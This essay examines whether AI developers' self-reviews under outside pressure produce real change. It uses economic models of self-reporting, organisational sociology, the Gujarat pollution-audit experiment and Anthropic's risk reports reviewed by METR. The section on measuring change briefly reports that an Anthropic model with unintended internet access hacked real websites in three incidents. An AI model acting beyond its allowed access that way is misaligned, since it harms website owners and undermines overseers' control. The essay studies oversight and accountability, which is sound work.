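# Do self-reviews by AI developers under external pressure produce real change?

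## What a self-review is and what would count as real change

A self-review is an examination of an organisation's own conduct, carried out by the organisation itself or by someone it picks and pays. Hospitals carry them out after an unexpected death, banks after a fraud, and police forces after a shooting. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) examine, for example, how a chatbot came to give dangerous advice, or whether they kept the safety promises they made a year earlier. They usually do this under outside pressure, and they often publish what they find. Supporters point out that insiders know where to look, while critics doubt that a company under pressure will look hard or do much about what it finds.

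### Who reviews whom

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish three kinds of review by who conducts them. Staff may review their own employer. The organisation may hire an outside firm under a contract that sets the scope of the work. Or a regulator, journalist, non-profit or other outsider may review the organisation on their own authority, without being hired by it. The first two count as self-reviews here because the organisation chooses and pays the reviewer.

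Writers on AI disagree about what to call an audit firm hired by the company it audits. Cen and Alur call it an external auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European AI law, uses "second-party". Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people would call the same firm a "third party", although its fee may disqualify it as external oversight. So when a company announces a third-party audit, readers can't tell from the phrase who chose the auditor or who paid.

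Reviews of AI companies involve a trade-off between access and independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of these companies, notes that a company's own statements draw on inside access but carry a conflict of interest. Assessors without that conflict often cannot see enough to judge the risk.

Some reviews combine features of these arrangements. In October 2026 three staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a safety report by the AI company Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic could veto publication or cut any passage. Anthropic cut nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. For its *Review of the "Risks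 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR saw extensive internal data. Anthropic kept a redaction right, the power to remove passages before publication, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, which makes METR an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor working inside the developer. For hybrids like these, the label matters less than who chose the reviewer, who paid, what the reviewer could see, and who could stop publication.

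### What sets a review off

External pressure on a company takes five main forms. The lawsuit and the newspaper story below are imaginary; the other examples are real.

- A legal order. The European Union's Digital Services Act obliges very large online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society and to undergo a yearly independent audit, with fines that can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, as Cen and Alur report.
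- A threat of regulation. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026 while the administration, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, was considering whether to make it binding.
- A lawsuit. A family sues over advice that a chatbot gave their child, and the company needs to know what its records contain before a court does.
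- Press exposure. A newspaper prints leaked conversations, and the company announces a review the next morning.
- A public pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish how they would test for severe risks and manage them, which gave critics a text to hold them to.

### What AI developers publish about themselves

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts. Brundage and colleagues set the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the best available. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic clearly qualify, but a shop that uses one of their models on its customer-service page does not.

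Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a set threshold. One common threshold is the ability to significantly help people with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon. The developer promises that if its tests show this ability, it will strengthen the filters on the model's answers and tighten security against theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks then in existence. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Many of the measures are voluntary (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025), but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with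 it.

A risk report applies the framework to the present. It is the developer's own written argument about how dangerous its current models are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, calls for one every three to six months. Each report has to name the threats considered, give the test results, describe the protections in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks that remain. Company experts draft it, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and one other senior official approve it. (A system card, by contrast, accompanies the release of a particular model.)

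The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The chapter also lists its own limitations and includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. But the policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers models past a high capability threshold and the public version omits important material, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. By default, a risk report is a self-review. The research institute GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still rests largely on self-reporting.

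### Four levels of response

An organisation can respond to a review at four levels. *Restatement* means the review concludes that existing practice was sound. *Procedural change* means the organisation introduces new policies, committees, staff training or reporting lines. *Change of conduct* means it makes a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, such as withdrawing a product or stopping a training run (the long computation that produces a model). *Change of outcome* means the harm or breach that prompted the review becomes rarer.

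In an invented case, a company called Tansy runs a chatbot, and in March a newspaper reports that the chatbot told several heart patients to double their next dose after missing one. In October Tansy publishes a review, which might include these six sentences.

| Sentence in Tansy's review | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant's safety settings were working as designed." | Restatement | Tansy found nothing to fix. |
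| "We have formed a Health Answers Committee, which meets monthly." | Procedural change | The sentence leaves open whether the committee has ever decided anything. |
| "Every engineer on the product has taken a course in medical risk." | Procedural change | Training may or may not alter how engineers build the product. |
| "In April we switched off all answers about dosage, and 8% of our subscribers left." | Change of conduct | Tansy gave up revenue. |
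| "We moved our next release from May to July to finish new safety tests." | Change of conduct, perhaps | It counts only if Tansy could and would have released in May. If the engineers were running late anyway, the delay cost nothing. |
| "In random samples of 10,000 conversations, wrong advice about medicines fell from 40 cases in March to 11 in September." | Change of outcome | The claim concerns the harm itself, though Tansy drew the samples and did the counting. |

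The table sorts claims, any of which could be false. Sometimes a review restates existing practice because that practice was sound, and inventing a reform to please the newspapers would do no good. But outsiders who ask for real change are asking about conduct and outcomes. A committee matters if it changes either, and it may not. Scholars of organisations call a lasting gap between formal policy and actual practice *decoupling*.

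Procedural change can also loosen a rule. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety framework and listed where it had fallen short. According to its web page on the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that every lapse posed minimal risk, which is restatement. It also began to track gaps in its testing and lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush. Both are procedural changes. The longer interval may be justified, but it will make late tests rarer simply by moving the deadline, so a change of outcome should be measured against the original three months.

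Checks on outcomes are rarer than checks on procedure. Under Anthropic's current policy, a third party is to examine about once a year whether the company followed its main commitments, but this review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Bengio and colleagues cite a study of twenty organisations that report on their AI practices under an international scheme. The study found that few of them systematically checked whether the controls in their documents matched real-world results.

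### Why change is hard to measure

The effect of a review is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody has a record of the second. Tansy might have switched off dosage answers on its lawyers' advice the day the newspaper came out, even without a review. The usual remedy is to compare the company with a similar one that had no scandal. This works badly in AI, because a scandal at one developer alarms the others. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes an example. Anthropic had run an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. The company noticed only during a large retrospective review, which was triggered by trouble at its rival OpenAI. A comparison that treated Anthropic as unaffected by OpenAI's trouble would have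 underestimated what the pressure achieved.

Timing can also make a review look more effective than it was. Organisations review themselves after unusually bad periods, which tend to be followed by better ones anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a chatbot causes an average of ten serious incidents a quarter, occurring independently and at random. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events, about one quarter in twenty will have sixteen or more by chance. If the press notices such a quarter and the company responds with a review that changes nothing, the expected number for the next quarter is still ten, so incidents will fall by more than a third on average. The company can truthfully publish that drop. Comparing later quarters with the long-run average would correct for this effect, but that takes years of consistent records on a product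 that may change every few months.

Honesty distorts the count in the other direction, because a thorough review can make a company look worse even as it becomes safer. The number of faults in a review is the number that exist multiplied by the share the reviewers find. If a company has 100 faults and finds a fifth of them, it reports 20. If it then fixes 20 and finds half of the remaining 80 in a more thorough search, it reports 40, twice as many as before.

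Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how hard it is to interpret a company's admissions. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months it had handled contractors' conversations without the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the document. Some readers will conclude that the company is getting worse. Mowshowitz was somewhat reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to admit them all. He attributes the higher rating to increased uncertainty. Both readings fit the published facts, and the number of admissions alone does not show which is right.

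### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can help predict when an organisation gains from looking for its own faults, but not how much it gains. Field experiments come closest to measuring that. If researchers randomly select which firms choose their own checker, luck and bad quarters affect both groups alike, so a lasting difference between the groups is evidence that the arrangement caused it. Such experiments need a large number of similar firms, and frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy. Industry statistics are a rare source of evidence on outcomes because they can track accidents or violations across many firms for years, but firms that volunteer to police themselves may have been different from the start.

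Case studies follow one organisation closely enough to show whether a new committee ever overruled anyone, but researchers tend to choose notorious cases, where some recovery was likely anyway. Collections of hospital investigations are more representative and show what reviewers recommend when accidents are routine. Studies of AI safety frameworks show what developers promise and how those promises shift, and developers' own reviews show what they are willing to admit, but neither can establish that conduct changed.

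Independent verification is a check of a company's claims by someone the company does not control, using evidence beyond what it publishes. It can reveal disagreements that the company's own document would not show. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. A single check tests whether a self-review got its facts right, but finding out whether the company then behaved differently requires a later check.

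## Why an organisation would or would not look for its own faults

An organisation often finds it easier to leave its faults alone than to look for them. Economists treat the decision to look as depending on how likely the organisation thinks it is to be caught. Sociologists ask what purpose a review serves once it exists, and they disagree about whether one done for show can later become meaningful.

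### Owning up to a fault the firm knows about

Getting an organisation to confess a fault it knows about is easier than getting it to look for faults it doesn't. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models people who know exactly what harm they have done and must decide whether to report it. An enforcement agency examines each person with probability p and fines the guilty an amount s, but offers a lower fine, r, to anyone who reports before being examined. A guilty person who cares only about the expected fine will confess if r is no more than p times s. For example, if the chance of being examined is one in ten and the full fine is $50m, a reduced fine of up to $5m is low enough to produce a confession.

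The discount need not weaken deterrence. If the agency sets r equal to p times s, offenders expect to pay the same amount whether or not they confess, so the offence is no more attractive than before. The agency also saves the cost of examining those who confess, and people who dislike risk face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts offered in practice for confessing were often too small to persuade offenders to come forward. They also noted that some offenders do not know they have offended. A firm may use a chemical without realising that it is legally regulated as a toxin. A discount for confessing is no use to such a firm unless it first looks for violations and finds one.

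### How looking can raise the bill

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that monitoring employees for crime can hurt the firm that does it. Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit on the job, even if it tried to stop them and reported them itself. Monitoring lowers the company's expected penalties by deterring some crimes, but raises them by creating evidence of the crimes that still happen. For example, a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls will prevent some fraud, but investigators can subpoena the tapes.

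Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give a numerical example of this. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities catch each offence with probability 1/5. With monitoring, only three do, but the probability rises to 1/2. If the fine is F per offence, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. Monitoring therefore prevents two offences but raises the firm's expected fines by half. A larger F doesn't help, because it raises both totals in proportion. They propose making the penalty depend on a duty to monitor, so that only firms that fail to monitor properly pay it.

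American sentencing rules have offered something like this since 1991, with lower fines for companies that run compliance programmes, report themselves and cooperate. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) argues that the discounts are too small, especially for large firms whose managers took part in the crime, where prosecutors most need inside help. Crimes at publicly held companies lasted as long after the rules took effect as before, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it. On average, only one convicted company a year had reported itself, but that figure is hard to interpret because since 1999 federal prosecutors have often chosen not to prosecute companies that come forward, which is a much bigger reward than a smaller fine.

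In a well-known pollution case, the Coors Brewing Company paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. It disclosed the findings, and the state sought more than $1m in fines for violations it would never otherwise have known about. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, used the case to introduce a model in which a firm has to investigate before it can fix anything. Firms in the model investigate too little for two reasons. First, investigating makes a fine more likely for problems that cost more to fix than the harm they do, which is close to Arlen's point. Second, a firm values a repair at the fine it avoids, and it might well have escaped that fine by staying ignorant, so the repair is worth less to the firm than to the people it protects.

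Pfaff and Sanchirico's solution is to fine firms more heavily if they have not investigated themselves. Regulators can rarely see how hard a firm looked, so the fine would depend on clues. In one example, the regulator catches 30% of violators that investigated themselves and 15% of those that did not. It finds an incriminating internal document in 70% of the first group's cases and 20% of the second's. If the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there isn't, the expected fine for both kinds of firm equals the harm they cause. (The paper prints the first multiple as one-third, but its probabilities require one and a third.) The document lowers the fine because it is evidence that the firm investigated. Another of their proposals adds a fine for any fault that the firm would have fixed had it known, whereas criminal law usually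 punishes violators more severely if they did know.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's product may have a serious fault. The probability that the fault exists is q = 0.4. Outsiders, such as a regulator or a journalist, find an existing fault with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty F of $50m. A review costs $1m and finds an existing fault with probability 0.8. Disclosing and repairing a fault costs $4m and settles the matter. In millions of dollars, the company expects to pay:

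- without a review, 0.4 × p × 50 = 20p;
- with a review, 1 + (0.4 × 0.8 × 4) + (0.4 × 0.2 × p × 50) = 2.28 + 4p.

The last term in the second line covers faults that the review misses. The two costs are equal when 16p = 2.28, so the review pays for itself only if p exceeds about 0.14. Disclosing a fault already found has a lower threshold of 0.08, above which $4m is less than 50p.

| Chance that outsiders find the fault | Expected cost without a review | Expected cost with a review | Would it disclose a fault it had found? | Does it look? |
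|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $1.0m | $2.0m (it keeps quiet about what it finds) | No | No |
| 0.10 | $2.0m | $2.68m | Yes | No |
| 0.20 | $4.0m | $3.08m | Yes | Yes |
| 0.50 | $10.0m | $4.28m | Yes | Yes |

At p = 0.1, the leniency that Kaplow and Shavell recommend works, because the company would rather disclose a known fault and pay $4m than face an expected $5m. But it still prefers not to look for faults. Such a company can sincerely say that it discloses every serious fault it knows about.

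External pressure works by changing p or F. If a scandal at a competitor leads journalists and regulators to scrutinise the whole industry, p might rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and the review would then go ahead. Anthropic found hacking incidents by its own AI during a search prompted by trouble at OpenAI. This fits the pattern, though the public facts don't show how likely the company thought exposure was.

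The public would want the review at any p. If the fault does $50m of damage whether or not anybody traces it to the company, society's expected loss is $20m without a review and $6.28m with one. At p = 0.1, the company turns down a review worth almost $14m to society to save itself $0.68m. A fine slightly above $0.68m for skipping the review would change its decision, provided the regulator could tell whether a review was genuine.

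Raising the penalty can also encourage a company to look for faults. With the $4m settlement on offer and p still at 0.1, the company will look once F passes about $71m. But suppose there is no settlement, and a written finding raises the chance that outsiders learn of the fault to 0.5, through a leak or a subpoena. With F at $50m, a fault that the company finds now costs it an expected $25m. The total expected cost is $1m + $8m + $0.4m = $9.4m with a review, against $2m without. Doubling F raises these totals to $17.8m and $4m, so the heavier penalty gives the company more reason not to look. Whether tougher punishment encourages self-review therefore depends on how the law treats companies that report their own faults.

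### What the arithmetic leaves out

The company in the example is a single decision-maker. In a real company, the executive who would order the review may have left before any penalty arrives, or may fear that a bad finding will end their career even though it costs the firm only $4m. Coffee (2022) describes managers as the people least deterred by the threat of punishment and best placed to monitor a company and change what it does.

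The example also assumes that everybody cares only about money. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) notes that most scholars of the subject work from a theory of narrow self-interest. But engineers may want to know whether their product hurts people, however low p is. The company in the example also knows p and q, which nobody knows for a new kind of product, and it decides only once, so nothing it learns can make the next fault less likely. Allowing for conscience and learning would make genuine reviews more common than the calculation suggests.

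A more worrying omission is that companies choose how hard their reviewers look. Suppose courts halve the penalty for any company that has carried out a review, and a shallow review that finds nothing costs $0.2m. In millions of dollars, the company now expects to pay 0.2 + 10p with the shallow review and 2.28 + 2p with a serious one. The shallow review costs less than no review when p is above 0.02, and the serious review costs less than the shallow one only when p is above 0.26. At p = 0.2, the company in the original example carried out a serious review, but it would now choose the shallow one because any review earns the reduced penalty.

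### Reviews for show

Sociologists had described this kind of behaviour long before, and they did not think it required cynical calculation by managers. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. A school needs certified teachers and a timetable to count as a school. Schools check much less closely whether pupils learn, which is harder to establish. When the expected structure interferes with daily work, organisations decouple the two, keeping the structure on paper while the work goes on as before. Meyer and Rowan also predicted that such organisations would avoid close evaluation of themselves, because it might expose the mismatch.

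That prediction looks dated now that audits and impact reports are so common. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) revised the theory to account for them. Decoupling of that kind still occurs, but they thought a gap between means and ends was becoming more common. In a company with this gap, the safety committee meets and the staff take their training, but nobody knows whether either makes the product safer. This is harder to spot than hypocrisy because everyone involved is busy and may well be sincere, and an inspector who checks only whether the company follows its procedures will pass it.

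Edelman studied how structures with little substance win legal approval. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but said little about how employers should comply. Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) described how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which showed attention to the law and left managers a good deal of freedom. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated such structures as evidence of fair treatment. Employers had in effect helped to write the standard by which courts judged them. Something similar could happen in AI, where developers were publishing safety frameworks before California made them compulsory.

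Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, used this to attack the legal remedy that Arlen and Kraakman favour. Courts reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme, but the outward signs of one are easy to copy and judges have little means of telling whether it works. Companies that profit from misconduct can buy those signs and continue as before. Honest companies have to buy them too, in case something goes wrong, so society pays for a great deal of compliance that may prevent nothing. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably do want their firms to obey the law, but objects that the rule rewards them and their less scrupulous competitors equally. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, adds that a company can become less careful once it has bought enough compliance to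 shift the blame onto "wayward" employees.

Even an honest and thorough review can leave an organisation's basic decisions unquestioned. Argyris (1977), in *Double Loop Learning in Organizations*, compared most organisational learning, which he called single-loop, to a thermostat that switches the heating on when a room falls below the set temperature. Double-loop learning, which organisations rarely manage, also involves questioning whether the setting is right. In one of his cases, a large corporation abandoned a product after losing more than $100m. At least five people, three of them plant managers, had known six years earlier that it was failing. They had tried to solve the production problems and then written memos, which middle managers toned down because senior executives were enthusiastic about the product. Staff could discuss how to improve the product, but not whether to make it.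 If Argyris is right, reviewers at an AI developer would readily recommend better tests before a release but seldom question whether the release schedule was sensible.

### The case for requiring self-review

Supporters of self-regulation knew about most of these dangers and tried to guard against them. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and the company's own inspectors enforce them. If management overrules the inspectors, the head of compliance has a legal duty to tell the agency. The agency also checks the inspectors' work. It starts with persuasion but can escalate to warnings, fines and finally revoking the company's licence. In terms of the worked example, the duty to report makes it harder to bury a finding, and the agency's checks make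 a sham review riskier.

A government can tell companies what equipment to install, tell them what results to achieve, or make them plan for safety themselves. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that planning rules suit industries where the government can't easily measure the harm and where firms differ from one another or change their technology quickly. In meat processing, one of their cases, inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal microbes. Since 1996 American rules have required each plant to work out where contamination could enter, set limits at those points, keep records and correct any lapse. Frontier AI plausibly meets both conditions, since its worst harms are hard to measure in advance and its methods change every few months.

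They separate the decision to look from the decision to act. In one of their scenarios, a company doesn't plan because it expects planning to cost more than it will yield, but it would gladly carry out a plan's recommendations. This is the worked example at p = 0.1, and the government only needs to require the planning. Massachusetts built a law on this idea. Factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals have to draw up plans for using less, but they don't have to follow the plans or publish them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. The factories were reporting on themselves, and "some" may mean the cheapest ones, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the view that compulsory self-examination produces only paperwork.

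Coglianese and Lazer think a different scenario is the most common, in which companies want neither to look nor to act. The government then has to enforce both, and forcing companies to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. They give the example of a company that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1m. Planning is worth an expected $100,000, so the company plans if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal an improvement that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the company spend $2m on it, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the company stops planning. Arlen reached much the same conclusion by studying corporate crime, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on whether one trusts companies.

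Parker (2002), in *The Open Corporation*, thought that the regulator's main job should be to judge how well a company examines and corrects itself. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, likewise describe the government as a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to manage themselves and can check whether they do so adequately. Parker added the condition that the company be open to people outside it. Employees, customers and neighbours need ways to contest managers' decisions, or the company will define its problems in whatever way suits it. This openness is partly an answer to Argyris, since outsiders have less reason to avoid awkward questions. But a regulator still has to be able to recognise good self-regulation. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by US government auditors which found that meat-plant inspectors typically lacked the expertise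 to evaluate the plants' safety plans.

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) defended the gap between words and deeds that critics routinely find in corporate social responsibility. They argued that talk is also a kind of action. When a company announces an ideal it hasn't reached, its staff can invoke that ideal in meetings and outsiders can hold the company to it. If companies could describe only what they had already achieved, many would promise less and never aim higher. So the mismatch that Meyer and Rowan saw as a stable arrangement may be an early stage of change. But unless someone says in advance how long that change should take, almost any broken promise can pass for one the company hasn't fulfilled yet.

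### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect companies under pressure to produce reviews, committees and policies, so finding them does not show which side is right. A better test is what companies do as inspection becomes more likely. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect them to keep their promises more often where a regulator is watching, and the worked example suggests the same. Edelman's work suggests that pressure may mainly produce more of the visible structures. Short and Toffel have tested whether regulatory pressure makes companies more likely to keep their promises.

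How hard a company looks for its own faults also depends heavily on whether outsiders can tell a serious review from a shallow one. Arlen and Kraakman's duty-based penalties, the fine for skipping a review and Parker's regulation of self-regulation all rely on someone being able to do so. If Krawiec is right that courts and agencies mostly can't, companies will probably drift towards shallow reviews, and a checker whom the company picks and pays will probably find suspiciously little. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat varied who chose and paid pollution auditors.

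Christensen and colleagues would expect a company's practice to move towards its promise over several years. Bromley and Powell would expect the gap between the two to last, and Laufer would expect the company to become less careful once the programme is in place. If the gap does close, it matters whether the company changed its practice or rewrote its promise to match what it already did. Successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks are useful evidence because they record changes to the promises.

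The recommendations in the reviews offer a further test. Argyris would expect them to call for training, checklists and better documentation, and to leave the organisation's goals alone. Parker would expect reviews to question those goals more often where outsiders have real influence. An AI developer's review might then recommend releasing a model later or not at all.

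## Experiments on who picks and pays the checker

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to undergo a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, so the audits were effectively self-reviews. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for half of a group of factories. They then measured how honest the audits were and how much the factories polluted.

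### The old system

The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and barred audit firms from checking the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor could also lose the certificate for filing a false report.

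Almost nobody trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants in the study that hired their own auditors said they paid 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably writing down readings they had never taken. The regulator barely looked at the reports, and for that reason factory owners went to court, unsuccessfully, to abolish the audits.

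### What the experiment changed

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose half of them to join the new scheme and randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in that half. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose figures best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

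Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. This let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements under both arrangements.

### False readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

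| Share of particle readings just under the limit | Auditor's reading | Repeat measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

The repeat measurements did not cluster just under the limit, which counts against two innocent explanations. Plants might have aimed just under the limit to spend as little as possible on filters, or a friendly regulator might have set the limit where most plants already were. In either case, the repeat measurements would have clustered there too. The auditors also failed to report that some plants were very clean, perhaps because inventing a passing figure cost less than documenting an excellent one.

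Across all the pollutants in the study, auditors hired by the plants reported about 85% of readings as legal when about 56% were. The new scheme cut that gap from 29 percentage points to about 5, reducing false claims of compliance by about four-fifths. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two arrangements and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme. The same firms reported more honestly when the plant did not pay them and someone might repeat their measurements, so the scheme did not simply attract more honest firms.

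### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that equals about 43 milligrams per litre, where the average reading was 191 and the limit was 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

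The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The plants that cut their pollution were the very dirty ones, and most of them stayed over the limit. This fits the regulator's pattern of enforcement. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Anybody who counted only compliant plants would have concluded that the reform achieved almost nothing.

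The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. The study is still rare experimental evidence that changing who picks and pays the checker, and how closely someone monitors the checker's work, can change outcomes. The result also depended on a regulator willing to punish plants, which had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten in the year before the study. The researchers expected plants to respond only if an honest bad report would cost them more than cleaning up.

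### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund, the repeat measurements and the accuracy bonus, because every plant in the scheme got all four. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change on its own.

There is some evidence about which parts of the new scheme mattered. Reported pollution under the scheme fell through the first year, then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began. That suggests the bonus mattered, although something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that the repeat measurements mattered too. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants that still hired them directly, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too. Extra income by itself probably did little, since audit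 firms working under both arrangements had the money either way but were more honest only under the new one.

Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Auditors can pocket a higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant, if nobody repeats their measurements. If plants still choose their auditors, those known for leniency still win business even when some readings are checked. And a randomly assigned auditor can't measure properly for a fee that doesn't cover the laboratory bill. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package but not for any single part. An AI developer that kept choosing and paying its evaluators but let someone recheck a few of their results would be trying something this experiment did not test.

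### More inspections

Alongside the first experiment, the same team ran a second on the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers think the random visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, which had the most to fear from an inspector. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator did this well with poor information about which plants were polluting,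 so better information, which honest audits could supply, would help it further.

A small experiment in Norway tested self-reporting more directly. The environmental agency randomly assigned some firms to audit themselves and others to receive an inspector, and the firms did not know they were part of an experiment. In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2013) found that the inspectors detected more violations than the self-audits did. Because the assignment was random, inspectors visiting worse firms can't explain the difference.

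The reason the self-audits found less is harder to establish. In the working-paper version, Telle (2012) called it "evasive reporting", while the published abstract uses the more neutral "under-reporting". Some firms may have hidden what they knew, and others may have misread the rules or not looked very hard. We can't tell which from a count of violations.

The agency also announced that it would inspect more often. The announcement had no effect on compliance, but an actual inspection substantially improved a firm's later compliance. Telle attributes the announcement's lack of effect to the agency's habit of issuing warnings. A firm that expects a warning before any fine loses little by waiting to be caught. In terms of the previous section's worked example, the agency raised p, the chance of detection, while F, the penalty, stayed close to zero for a first offence. After an inspection,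 the firm may expect closer attention and a real penalty next time. It may also have learned from the inspector what the rules require.

### Bias that the checker doesn't notice

Auditors who invent readings presumably know they are doing so. But much of an auditor's work requires judgement, and a favourable judgement may be sincere. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They called this "moral seduction".

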